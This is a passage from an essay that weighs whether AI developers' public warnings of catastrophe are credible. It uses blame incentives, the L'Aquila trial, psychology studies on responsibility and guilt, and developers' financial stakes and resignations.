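Someone who would suffer 99 times as much for a missed disaster as for a false alarm (F = 1, M = 99) should warn whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. Someone who would suffer three times as much for a false alarm (F = 3, M = 1) should keep quiet until the chance passes 75%. This difference comes from how other people would treat the speaker, so it could arise between two developers with the same moral views. Ruth's and Omar's thresholds, by contrast, differed because they disagreed about how bad silence would be.

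Now suppose a listener has no idea what a speaker privately thinks, and considers 0.1%, 2%, 10% and 80% equally likely. The average of those four figures is 23%. How far the listener should revise that average depends on the speaker's threshold:

| Costs to the speaker | Warns above | Average estimate if the speaker warns | Average estimate if the speaker is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = 1, M = 99 | 1% | 31% | 0.1% |
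| F = 3, M = 1 | 75% | 80% | 4% |

The warning "this could end in disaster" implies a much higher private estimate of the risk when it comes from the second speaker than when it comes from the first. The first speaker's silence is more informative than the second's, because someone with so much to lose by missing a disaster would keep quiet only if the danger seemed tiny.

Asking for a number avoids the threshold, but fear of blame can affect numbers too. A forecaster who says 10% can claim to have called disaster unlikely if none occurs, and to have warned everyone if one does. Brier scores remove this temptation, because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, but newspapers and the public don't judge forecasters that way. There is no sign that Hubinger chose his figure to protect himself from blame, and giving it brought him more criticism than saying nothing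 would have.

Extinction is a special case because it would leave nobody to blame anyone. If blame were the only cost, M would be zero and the threshold would be 100%, so a developer would never warn of extinction. Fear of blame therefore better explains warnings about disasters with survivors, such as a pandemic that someone designs with AI. Developers who warn of extinction must have some other motive, which might be conscience, a wish to prevent it or a wish for attention. In practice the two kinds of warning are hard to separate, since most people who fear extinction also fear lesser disasters that would leave survivors to ask why nobody spoke up.

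### The L'Aquila trial

A criminal case in Italy shows how quickly these consequences can change. Small tremors had been shaking the town of L'Aquila for months when an official commission met on 31 March 2009 to assess the danger. On 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors said that reassuring statements by Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the national Civil Protection Department, had persuaded residents to sleep indoors that night, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*.

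In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. Mackinnon (2014) wrote that they had faced jail for failing to predict the earthquake, but then explained that the charge was negligently playing down the risk. Eos describes the charge as inadequate assessment and false reassurance that contributed to 29 of the deaths. Physics World quotes a passage from the trial judge's 943 pages of reasons, in which he held that the defendants' "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation" made their guilt worse.

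An appeal court cleared the six scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. The judges found a proven link between an expert's words and the victims' actions only in his case, as The Scientist's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter* reported, and for only 13 of the 29 deaths. Italy's highest court confirmed the outcome a year later, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

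Between the first verdict and the appeal, an Italian seismologist could reasonably think that missing a disaster might mean prison. Suppose, for illustration, that a run of tremors has a 1 in 200 chance of leading to a major earthquake. A seismologist who considers a missed disaster 99 times as bad as a false alarm will warn only if the chance is above 1%, and so says nothing. If the prospect of prison makes a miss 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%. The seismologist now warns after every such run of tremors and is wrong 199 times out of 200. The risk of an earthquake hasn't changed, but residents who hear more warnings and don't know about the trial could easily think it has risen.

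The final rulings created a different incentive, because they upheld only the conviction of the man who had reassured the public. An expert who learns from this will avoid calling anything safe, but need not issue more warnings. If AI developers think this way, their failure to reassure people is weak evidence of danger. By the same reasoning, reassurance deserves some extra weight when it comes from someone who would be blamed if it proved wrong. One example is Hubinger's remark that the risk from present models is low, though his employer presumably welcomed it.

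Blame can also push experts towards raising alarms and then, within a few years, away from it. US intelligence agencies were blamed for missing the plot behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, which made staying silent riskier for them, and then for reporting Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that did not exist, which made false alarms riskier. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, writing for the US National Academies, warned that calls for "greater accountability" were too crude a remedy for such failures, and wanted careful field trials of any new system.

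### Whom developers answer to

None of these experiments tested AI developers, so applying their results to developers means working out what each audience developers answer to wants to hear and what it can check.

Colleagues probably have the most direct influence. A safety researcher usually knows what they think, and if Anna Wang is right that fear of catastrophe is common among her peers, agreeing with them means sounding alarmed. On a team that builds products, it may mean sounding calm. *Do the Right Thing* similarly found that, in a simulated meeting, having to answer for their decisions sometimes led real advertising agency staff to emphasize information acceptable to the people they felt accountable to over more accurate information. But colleagues are also the audience best able to spot a bad argument. A developer who tells them that a safety method has stopped working must expect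 detailed questions, which is close to the kind of accountability that Lerner and Tetlock found useful. Nobody on the team can question claims about how governments would handle a superintelligence as closely, so conformity is a bigger worry for those claims.

Employers mostly push their employees towards calm, at least in public, because they have customers and regulators to reassure. Pay aside, they can make an outspoken employee's working life difficult. This fits Coxon's claim that senior people soften their phrasing for the press. Anthropic is a more complicated case, because its leaders warn of catastrophe. Employees there may find it easier to be moderately alarmed than to call the danger negligible or say that the company should stop. Coxon no longer has to answer to his employer, but resigning publicly committed him to his position, and the 1989 experiment suggests that he will now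 find it easier to think of reasons why he was right.

The public knows much less. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2023) shows that even fully rational citizens, if poorly informed, can reward an official's bad decisions over good ones, so that accountability makes the official serve them worse. Similarly, a developer who gives a vivid interview about extinction might get more credit than one who spends the year fixing a fault nobody outside the company hears about.

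Whether public pressure encourages or discourages warnings depends on the public's mood. In the autumn of 2026 many people were already angry about AI, so a warning was unlikely to bring much ridicule. People who voiced the same fear in the mid-2000s risked more ridicule. If that mattered to them, it would have taken a higher private estimate of the risk to make them speak up than it would today, so their warnings imply a stronger belief, although few of them had built anything like a frontier system.

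Developers who care how posterity will judge them have a reason to warn. People looking back on a catastrophe would want to know who saw it coming, and would probably forgive many false alarms, so these developers have a large M and a small F. But nobody today knows what people in 2060 will think about AI, and people in the 1989 study were most self-critical when they didn't know their audience's views. A developer writing for posterity might do best to record the reasons for an estimate and what would change it.

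People with several audiences often have to put one first, as another study from the Accountable Governance project observes of public officials. Outsiders can sometimes tell which audience a developer puts first by comparing what the developer says in different places. If a developer gives the same probability of catastrophe in an anonymous survey, an internal memo and a television interview, the answer probably doesn't depend on the audience. A higher figure on television than in the survey would suggest that speaking to the public leads the developer to express more alarm, and a lower one would support Coxon's claim.

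## How feeling responsible changes the sense of danger

A developer who gives the same estimate of the danger in an anonymous survey and on television probably isn't tailoring it to an audience, but a feeling of responsibility may still influence it. The second step of the debunking argument is that this feeling raises developers' estimates regardless of how great the danger actually is. The closest experiments come mostly from clinical psychology, because people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) often feel personally responsible for preventing disasters such as fires and burglaries, and many repeatedly check stoves and locks.

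### Signing responsibility away

In *Responsibility in obsessive compulsive disorder*, Lopatka (1994) changed how responsible 30 people with OCD who checked compulsively felt, and measured how likely they thought harm was. At home, they did things that normally set off their checking, such as turning the stove on and off and walking into the next room without looking at it again. Lopatka and an adviser, Jack Rachman, published the experiment as a journal article in 1995.

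Each person did this under several written contracts. In one, the experimenter took complete responsibility for anything bad that happened, promised to pay for any damage and agreed to keep the participant's name out of it. In another, the participant took all the responsibility, including the blame and the cost. A control contract asked people to treat the situation as they usually would. They rated their feelings and expectations from 0 to 100 before and after signing, and the average ratings changed as follows:

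| Contract | Felt responsibility | Likelihood of harm | Severity of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the task as usual | 55 to 59 | 51 to 54 | 62 to 67 |
| Participant takes all responsibility | 56 to 90 | 57 to 60 | 62 to 74 |
| Experimenter takes all responsibility | 54 to 16 | 56 to 26 | 63 to 43 |

Lopatka had predicted that the contracts would not affect the estimated likelihood of harm, because signing one doesn't make a stove safer. Taking on responsibility barely changed the estimate, which rose three points, as it did under the control contract. Giving responsibility away lowered the estimate by 30 points, leaving it more than one standard deviation below the control rating.

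Lopatka suggests that extra responsibility may have had little effect because people already felt moderately responsible at the start, so their ratings soon reached the top of the scale. That explains only part of the difference, because felt responsibility rose by 34 points under one contract and fell by 37 under the other, and likelihood ratings could have risen well above 57.

The drop is the better evidence for the debunking argument, because an outsider who has never worked on AI resembles someone free of responsibility. But the contracts also changed accountability by promising or removing blame, and people's estimates of how likely they were to face criticism ranged from 17 to 74. The experimenter's offer may also have given participants some reason to think the danger was smaller, because a stranger who agrees to pay for a house fire probably doesn't expect one.

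The experiment also can't show whose estimates of AI risk are distorted. Lopatka's participants began by rating the likelihood of harm above 50 out of 100, which is far too high for an unchecked stove, so giving up responsibility made their estimates more accurate. Nobody knows the true risk from AI, so if responsibility makes developers' estimates higher than other people's, the developers may be overestimating the risk, or people who feel no responsibility may be underestimating it.

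If developers reacted as these participants did, those who left their companies might become calmer. Coxon, Turner and Hinton all left and remained alarmed. This is only weak evidence against a large effect of feeling responsible, since they may still feel responsible for what they built. Also, developers who calmed down after leaving would have had little reason to announce it.

### People without OCD

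Most developers presumably don't have OCD, so experiments on people without it are more relevant. In one from 1995, Robert Ladouceur and colleagues asked volunteers to sort pills by color. Those who believed other people's safety depended on the sorting hesitated more, checked more and worried more about mistakes. But people can reasonably check more when more is at stake, even if they don't think a mistake is more likely. Likewise, a developer may run extra safety tests out of care rather than pessimism.

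Arntz, Voncken and Goosen (2007), in *Responsibility and obsessive-compulsive disorder*, gave a classification task to people with OCD, people with other anxiety disorders and people with neither, and assigned high responsibility to some in each group and low responsibility to others. OCD patients with high responsibility checked more and reported more OCD-like experiences than every other group. To confirm that the manipulation had worked, the researchers used ratings of danger as well as responsibility. That makes sense for studying OCD, but it makes the experiment less useful here, because telling people that their mistakes could hurt someone gives them information about danger as well as making them feel responsible.

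An exploratory study by Lommen and colleagues measured perceived danger more directly. *Emotional Reasoning and Psychopathology* (Gangemi, Dahò and Mancini, 2021) reports that OCD patients in the study rated situations as more dangerous when feelings of responsibility were present, but healthy people and patients with other anxiety disorders did not. If developers are like the healthy group, the debunking argument fails at its second step. But imagining responsibility for a few minutes is very different from spending years building something that might kill people.

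All these tasks are also very different from forecasting a technology. A person who has just left a stove unchecked faces one familiar danger, acts alone and can soon find out what happened. Developers share responsibility with hundreds of colleagues for an unprecedented event that may be years away, and they can compare their estimates with other people's arguments. The experiments show that feeling responsible can change some people's sense of danger, but they don't show how much to adjust Hubinger's 10%.

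### Treating a feeling as evidence

Guilt might affect estimates of danger because people treat their feelings as evidence about the world, which psychologists call affect as information. Someone who feels uneasy may conclude that a situation is dangerous, even if the unease has another cause. Arntz and colleagues tested this in 1995 with stories about a crowded elevator. In one version, nothing goes wrong, but the reader suddenly becomes very anxious. In another, the elevator gets stuck and two people faint, but the reader smiles because one of them, an attractive acquaintance, has fallen into the reader's arms.

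Patients with anxiety disorders rated stories as more dangerous when the stories mentioned anxiety, whether or not anything had gone wrong. People without a disorder did so only marginally. Arntz and colleagues thought this could create a vicious circle, in which anxiety makes the world seem more dangerous and the apparent danger causes more anxiety.

Gangemi, Mancini and van den Hout (2007), in *Feeling guilty as a source of information about threat and performance*, tested guilt in the same way. They divided people without a clinical diagnosis by whether they were generally prone to guilt. Each participant wrote about a personal event that had made them feel guilty or anxious, or about a neutral one. Participants then imagined scenes such as leaving their parents' empty house to go to a pub with friends and later realizing they might not have checked the shutters. They estimated how likely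 it was that burglars had broken in and how badly their family would suffer.

Writing about guilt raised estimates of both likelihood and severity, but only among people prone to guilt. Writing about anxiety did not have this effect, so bad feelings in general can't explain it. This is the best experimental support for the second step of the debunking argument, because the remembered event had nothing to do with burglars. But a more innocent explanation is that someone who has just recalled a lapse of their own has some reason to suspect that they also forgot the shutters.

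Affect as information predicts that developers prone to guilt will give higher estimates than equally informed colleagues. The effect would probably be strongest on questions where they have little other evidence, such as how governments would handle a superintelligence, and weaker on questions about a model whose test results they can read. Developers might also find their guilt hard to set aside because, unlike the guilt of the people in the experiment, it is about the danger they are estimating. For the same reason, the agent-regret that Williams described would be risky to use as evidence. A developer who feels terrible because AI seems dangerous, and then treats that feeling as further evidence of danger, has counted the same reasons twice.

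### When guilt makes people optimistic

Other experiments found the opposite. Kouchaki, Oveis and Gino (2014), in *Guilt Enhances the Sense of Control and Drives Risky Judgments*, reasoned that guilt should make people more optimistic. People who feel guilty think they could have acted differently, which implies they were in control, and that sense of control might carry over to unrelated events. Earlier research had found that fear, which people associate with a lack of control, made them more pessimistic about risks, while anger, which they associate with control, made them more optimistic.

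In the first of six studies, 74 students wrote about an event that had made them feel guilty, one that had made them sad, or a typical afternoon. They then judged how likely various things were to happen to them, such as having a heart attack before 50 or failing to find a job for six months. On a seven-point scale of optimism, the guilty group averaged 5.16, the neutral group 4.76 and the sad group 4.47. The difference between the guilty and neutral groups was 0.58 standard deviations, which was only borderline statistically significant with about 25 people in each group.

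A later study in the series asked 150 people to imagine borrowing a friend's treasured bicycle. Half imagined forgetting to lock it and having it stolen, while the others imagined returning it safely. The first group then rated their control over things such as the economy 0.45 standard deviations higher than the second group did. Both groups' ratings were near the bottom of the scale, so even the people made to feel guilty thought they had little control.

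Harvard University revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after investigating allegations of data falsification in other papers. Gino denies the allegations. Many Co-Authors, a project in which Gino's collaborators reported where their data came from, lists none of these six studies as using data that Gino collected. This is some reassurance, although only one of the two co-authors responded.

Optimism about one's own career or heart health also differs from optimism about harm to other people. In 2007, Gangemi and colleagues asked participants about a burglary they might have caused that would hurt their family. That is closer to a developer's situation, so the result should probably count for more than those on heart attacks and job searches. However, Kouchaki and colleagues found their effect in people in general, not just those prone to guilt.

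Some of the researchers who ran the 2007 study later found that guilt made people more optimistic about how quickly they could finish chores. In *The Influence of Guilt Emotion on Time Evaluation*, Gangemi, Gragnani and colleagues (2025) asked 80 students in Palermo how long they would need for six household jobs, including making the bed and sorting 50 books. Those who had written about guilt estimated 98 minutes on average, compared with 130 for the neutral group, a difference of 0.7 standard deviations. Among people prone to guilt, whom guilt had made more pessimistic about burglars in the 2007 study, the averages were 71 and 127 minutes. The researchers had expected guilty people to be cautious and allow extra time.

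A guilty developer might therefore overestimate the danger of an unaligned AI and underestimate how long it would take to align it. The first error would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and the second would lower it. Gangemi, Rizzotto and colleagues also found no fixed link between guilt and caution in *Guilt emotion and decision-making under uncertainty*. Guilty people's preference for risky or safe options depended on whether they wanted to repair the harm or atone for it.

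### Harm from acting and from not acting

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people about vaccinating a child against a disease when the vaccine could kill. Many said they would refuse the vaccine even if it was less likely than the disease to kill the child. Tetlock and Boettger's drug experiment suggests that accountability can strengthen this reluctance, but someone deciding in private can feel it too.

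A developer with this bias would care more about people killed by a model they had released than about people who died because a helpful model came too late. The bias would make the developer more reluctant to release the model but, as in the drug experiment, not necessarily more pessimistic about it. People who refuse the vaccine already know its risk and refuse because they don't want to cause a death.

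Omission bias could even discourage warnings. Because speaking out is an action and keeping quiet is an omission, a developer may feel less guilty about harm that follows from silence than about a false alarm that might damage colleagues' work or frighten people for nothing. Continuing to build AI can also come to feel like the default, especially to someone who thinks a less careful company would take over if theirs stopped. The effect of omission bias therefore depends on what the developer regards as acting, which is hard to tell from outside.

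### Ways of playing the danger down

People who feel responsible for a danger also have a motive to believe that it is small. The psychologist Leon Festinger used the term cognitive dissonance for the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their behavior. Developers who see themselves as decent people but think their work could kill everyone can reduce this discomfort by leaving, or by staying and deciding that the danger is lower than they had thought. In 1968 Robert Knox and James Inkster found that people at a racetrack were more confident in their horse just after betting on it than just before, although betting did not change the horse's chances.

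Dissonance affects developers differently depending on their position. Someone who stays to make models more capable can feel better by lowering their estimate of the danger. Someone who has resigned over the danger has the opposite motive, because the sacrifice would look foolish if the danger were tiny. A safety researcher's job also makes more sense if the danger is real. Hubinger and Coxon could therefore both feel some pressure towards alarm, while a contented pretraining researcher could feel some pressure towards calm. People who listen mainly to safety staff and those who have resigned would then hear estimates that were too high, even if dissonance made developers as a whole too optimistic.

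Some developers may avoid feeling responsible. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people do harm without condemning themselves. They may tell themselves that the cause is noble, that others are doing worse, that their superiors made the decision, or that everyone involved shares the blame. They may also ignore or minimize the harm.

Of the forms of moral disengagement, only minimizing the harm requires a lower estimate of it. A developer who believes that rival companies are more reckless can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still feel little guilt. Hinton's "normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work, made his part in AI easier to bear without making AI any safer. Moral disengagement can therefore remove the guilt that critics blame for alarmed estimates without lowering the estimates. The debunking argument would be a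 poor fit for a developer who gives a high estimate but is calm about their own part.

Developers may also overestimate their power over what happens, a bias known as the illusion of control. The psychologist Ellen Langer found in the 1970s that people wanted much more money to sell a lottery ticket they had chosen than one they had been handed, although both had the same chance of winning. Developers have far more real control over their models than gamblers have over a lottery, which could make it harder for them to notice where that control ends.

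In Lopatka's study, participants who took on all the responsibility felt no more able to control the harm than they usually did. These results don't support the idea that responsibility creates an illusion of control in everyone. Lopatka thought this combination of high responsibility and little control might explain why compulsive checking so often occurs with depression. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence sounds more like that combination than like an illusion of control.

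Yoshua Bengio thinks optimism is a serious temptation for developers. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he mentions wishful thinking and argues that because the future risks are so uncertain, developers can easily "convince themselves that they will find a sufficient solution". He writes that he, like most AI researchers, wrongly expected anything as capable as ChatGPT to be decades away, but he does not say that he played down the danger to protect his conscience. Bengio believes the danger is serious, so he suspects calm developers of bias, just as skeptics suspect alarmed ones. He explains how developers could become too optimistic but does not show how many have.

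### If nobody knows the direction

It is unknown whether feeling responsible makes developers see more or less danger overall. Guilt raised estimates of one kind of risk among people prone to guilt, but made people more optimistic in other experiments. Giving up responsibility made harm seem less likely to people with OCD, but in the study that included healthy people, feeling responsible didn't change how dangerous they thought a situation was. Developers who keep building could also be too calm because of dissonance and the illusion of control. The second step of the debunking argument might be true of some developers, but critics can't assume it is true of most.

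This uncertainty doesn't justify taking the alarm at face value either. In the earlier worked example, one alarm raised a listener's estimate from 5% to 9.5% if responsibility had no effect on developers. If responsibility made them worry more readily, with a 90% chance of alarm when the danger was high and 70% when it was low, the estimate rose only to 6.3%. If responsibility instead makes developers play the danger down, so that those chances are 50% and 10%, the estimate would rise to 21%. The alarm would be stronger evidence in that case because developers would have raised it despite their reluctance.

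A listener who considers these two distortions equally likely should average the chances of alarm under each. The average is 70% if the danger is high and 40% if it is low, a likelihood ratio of 1.75, so one alarm raises the estimate to 8.4%. An undistorted developer's alarm would raise it to 9.5%, so not knowing the direction of the bias only slightly weakens the evidence from a single alarm.

Ten alarms lose much more of their value as evidence than one does. If responsibility affects all ten developers in the same direction, their unanimous alarm suggests that responsibility is probably making them worry too readily. In this example, the ten alarms multiply the listener's odds by about 12 and raise the estimate to 39%. Without the distortion, they would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the estimate to 98%. Critics therefore have a stronger case for objecting to a count of alarmed developers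 than for dismissing any one of them.

A company could test the effect directly with a short experiment. It could ask half its developers, chosen at random, to write about their own part in building its latest model, and the other half about something neutral. All of them would then anonymously estimate the chance of catastrophe. If writing about their own part made developers feel more responsible and also changed their estimates, the company would learn at least the direction of the short-term effect. The test could miss the effect of a feeling that had built up over years, and if most developers already feel as responsible as they can, a few minutes of writing might not change anything.

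## Money, reputation and who gets heard

Many AI developers own stock in the company they work for, or soon will. At OpenAI, which has about 4,000 employees, stock options have averaged $1.5 million a person, according to CTech's *OpenAI is paying $1.5 million per employee in equity*. With that much money at stake, critics suspect that developers' warnings are good for business, and that some people get more attention by sounding alarmed. Both suspicions are mainly about public warnings, but money and attention can also influence what developers privately believe and which of them the public hears from.

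### Advertising, distraction and rules for rivals

Cynics say that AI companies warn of catastrophe to advertise how powerful their products are, to draw attention away from harm that AI already does, or to seek rules that only a few big firms could satisfy. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all three explanations "clearly false", but the third is harder to dismiss than he allows.

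Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the warnings work as advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope for trillion-dollar stock market listings, but AI is enormously expensive and its business model remains speculative. The companies therefore need investors and customers to believe that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, and saying it could wipe out civilization makes it sound that way. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real and that the people warning about them may not intend to sell anything. His account is compatible with the warnings being good evidence, because a warning can help a company even if its staff would give it only when they were worried.

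The theory that the warnings are advertising doesn't fit their wording very well. An AI company can boast about its models without saying that they might kill people, just as a carmaker can boast about speed without mentioning crashes. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence fits the theory especially badly. It also isn't clear that investors welcomed the September warnings. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, acknowledges that AI stocks fell in the days around them. But stocks fall for many reasons, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded yet.

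Lennard's own charge is that the warnings are a distraction. Executives warned of extinction just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms. Lennard declines to speculate about what the executives believe, but argues that the warnings are convenient for them either way. This is a reasonable complaint about what politicians and newspapers pay attention to, but it gives no reason to think the danger is small. It also assumes that worry about extinction crowds out worry about data centers and classrooms. If Lichtenberg is right that anger about data centers helped Coxon's post spread, the two worries may have strengthened each other.

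Andrew Ng writes in *The Psychology of AI Doom* that companies training large models have pushed governments to put heavy regulatory burdens on competitors, including those that release their models openly. Some people could also make money by helping companies comply with new rules. A slowdown that applied to every company might benefit whichever one was ahead when it began.

Alexander answers that Dario Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei hired a policy adviser named Page Hedley, who suggested that AI companies form a coalition and eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept coming back to how the company could raise more money and win. So at least one executive did not think cooperating on safety would help the company beat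 its competitors.

This history is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent the fear to protect the company he now runs. It is much weaker evidence that his current proposals are free of self-interest, because someone who sincerely fears a technology can still prefer the rule that costs his own company least. There is more reason to distrust the details of a law that an AI company drafts than to distrust its employees when they say they are afraid.

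### Attention and consistency

Ng also says he has seen individuals start with mild statements about the dangers of AI, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. Some then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they said earlier. This pressure could affect someone who owns no stock and has no employer, so it is harder to rule out than a corporate plot.

The same could happen to skeptics, who can get attention for calling the danger science fiction. A taste for attention should push a person's estimates up over the years, while a wish for consistency should keep them steady. Geoffrey Hinton has had as much attention as anyone. Alexander reports that Hinton put the chance of destruction at between 10% and 50% after leaving Google in 2023, and in September 2026 Hinton called 10% reasonable. His estimates have not risen, though one person's figures are limited evidence.

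Ng concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he prefers to argue about policies on their merits.

### Saying what costs you

People tend to believe a statement more readily when it hurts the person who makes it, and US law has a version of this idea. Courts normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts, partly because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. The *Federal Rules of Evidence* make an exception when the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so contrary to their financial or legal interests that a reasonable person "would have made [it] only if the person believed it to be true". In a criminal case, a confession of this kind also needs corroborating circumstances.

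The rule is mostly about sincerity, but its drafters went slightly further. In a note that New Jersey Courts quote, they assumed that people don't say something damaging to themselves unless satisfied "for good reasons" that it is true. Such a statement does suggest that the speaker thought about it first, but it can't show that the speaker was in a position to know whether it was true.

The Supreme Court read the exception narrowly in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). A man caught with cocaine admitted his own part and also said the drugs belonged to Williamson. The Court held that the exception covers only the remarks that incriminate the speaker, not whatever else he says. In the passage FindLaw reproduces, the Court bases this on the "common sense notion" that even people who aren't especially honest avoid falsely incriminating themselves. They don't have the same reason to avoid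 incriminating someone else.

Listeners can likewise judge each of a developer's remarks separately. When Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, he was admitting a gap in the work he leads, and Zeteo responded by asking whether producing that plan wasn't his job. In the same post, he said Anthropic was trying its best. That remark favors his employer, so the admission doesn't make it more credible.

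*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a 1978 experiment in which the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied how listeners reason about such things. Participants read about a town whose main employer could either overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or do it gradually and risk permanently polluting a river. They then read a speech by a mayoral candidate who took the environmental side. Some participants knew that he had past ties to either environmental or industrial interests. Others knew that his audience was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and businesspeople who relied on tourism.

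The speech was less persuasive when the candidate's background or audience could explain why he gave it. Participants thought a candidate with an environmental background was sincere but biased, which the researchers called knowledge bias. They thought a candidate who was telling a friendly audience what it wanted to hear was insincere, which the researchers called reporting bias. The candidate was more persuasive when his background or audience had led participants to expect the opposite view. The experiment did not test whether these judgments were correct, but the distinction between the two biases is useful here.

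The marketing charge is that developers claim more fear than they feel (reporting bias), while the debunking argument is that their beliefs about the danger are themselves distorted (knowledge bias). Giving up money is good evidence against the marketing charge, because someone who is only pretending to be afraid has little reason to do it. But it does little to answer the debunking argument, because a developer whose guilt had inflated her estimate of the danger would give up her shares as willingly as one whose estimate was correct.

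Listeners also take a speaker's expertise into account. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, asked people to judge the value of used cars using estimates from friends of the buyer, friends of the seller and neutral parties. The source's ties to the buyer or seller affected people's judgements more when the source knew a lot about cars. This makes sense, because people give an expert's estimate more weight, so any correction for bias matters more. When listeners regard a developer as an expert, it is therefore more important to know whether the developer's interests favour overstating or understating the risk.

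### What Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in 2024. He refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize the company. This put his equity at risk, which was worth about $2 million according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024). In an online discussion started by a forum user, simeon_c, Kokotajlo said the equity was hard to value but he thought it would have been at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed that his family would be left with the other 15%, which is roughly $350,000 if TIME's figure is right.

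Kokotajlo may not have lost the money in the end. After the clause became public, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity (shares an employee has already earned) and would not do so if people declined to sign. But Kokotajlo expected to lose the money when he refused, which is what matters for judging his sincerity. He refused so that he would remain free to criticize OpenAI, but he doesn't seem to have been seeking attention. He wrote that he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say and was "a bit scared of media attention".

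According to Alexander, Kokotajlo now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. He runs a nonprofit that warns about AI, so his job and reputation depend on people taking the danger seriously. His refusal in 2024 is therefore better evidence of his sincerity than anything he has said since.

Alexander writes that Coxon likely gave up millions of dollars too, but this is a guess, and Axios, which interviewed Coxon, gave no value for his stock. Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and that employees must stay for six before their stock vests. He had not yet earned any shares, whereas Kokotajlo risked shares that were already his. Still, Coxon's first shares were only two months away, and someone who cared mainly about money would presumably have waited.

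Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns equity in OpenAI, and would profit if talk of AI's power made every AI company more valuable. But he publicly accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and any slowdown that followed would probably hurt its shares. On the whole, his financial interest seems to have favored keeping quiet.

### People who warn but stay

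Most of the alarmed developers have kept their jobs. One of them, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of surviving this. Zeteo, which reprinted his post, asked whether he and his colleagues would do that once Anthropic's stock market listing had made them rich. The question is a little unfair, because destroying shares wouldn't make anyone safer. Selling them to pay for safety research might, so what Thomas does with the money could be some evidence of how much he meant it.

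Staying at an AI company is weak evidence that an employee's alarm is insincere. She may think AI is very dangerous but also think that the work will go ahead regardless and that she can make it a little safer, or she may need the salary. Suppose that in a given year 80% of employees who privately put the chance of extinction at 10% stay in their jobs, as do 95% of those who think it negligible. If a listener initially thinks an employee is equally likely to be in either group, learning that she stayed should lower the probability that she is in the first group only from 50% to 46%.

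An employee's decision to stay would be stronger evidence if worried people usually left. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Sharon Goldman (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI left the company within several months. If only half of the worried employees in the example stayed, the listener's figure would fall noticeably, to 34%, but many true believers would still have stayed.

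How much an employee risks by giving a warning also depends on the company. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) recounts that after Coxon resigned, Amodei said he mostly agreed with Coxon, and also set out how Anthropic would go on developing AI. An Anthropic employee who says AI could kill everyone is therefore repeating something close to the chief executive's view.

### Employers and calm

Interests can distort people's judgement even when they aren't thinking about money. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up equity was a "huge proportion of my net worth" and that it stressed him, but he suspected that most of his former colleagues didn't dwell on theirs. If working for a company influences them anyway, research on other industries suggests that it makes them less alarmed.

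*Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) compared how 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, judged the risks of chemicals. Toxicologists who worked in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. In a shortened version of the paper, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic report that industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than the others that animal tests in general predict effects on people. But when a test was said to show that a chemical caused cancer, they tended to be less confident than the others that it applied to humans, so their trust in animal tests seems to have depended on whether the results were bad for the product.

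Later surveys found similar differences elsewhere. In Britain, *Evaluating Chemical Risks* reported that industry toxicologists viewed chemicals more favorably than academic toxicologists did. In Canada, *Intuitive Toxicology II* found that toxicologists' technical judgements were associated with where they worked, as well as their gender and worldview.

None of these surveys can show that the jobs changed anyone's mind, because people who already thought chemicals were safe may have been more willing to work for chemical companies. The cause hardly matters to a listener, because if industry scientists are usually calmer than their peers, alarm from inside an industry is surprising and deserves extra weight.

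AI may be an exception, though. Chemical companies don't attract recruits by saying that their products might end humanity, whereas some leading AI companies are led by people who feared the technology before they built it. The toxicologists are probably a better guide to people who build products than to safety teams, and they may also be a good guide to founders without that earlier fear. Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion, says he isn't worried about extinction.

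### Paying for silence

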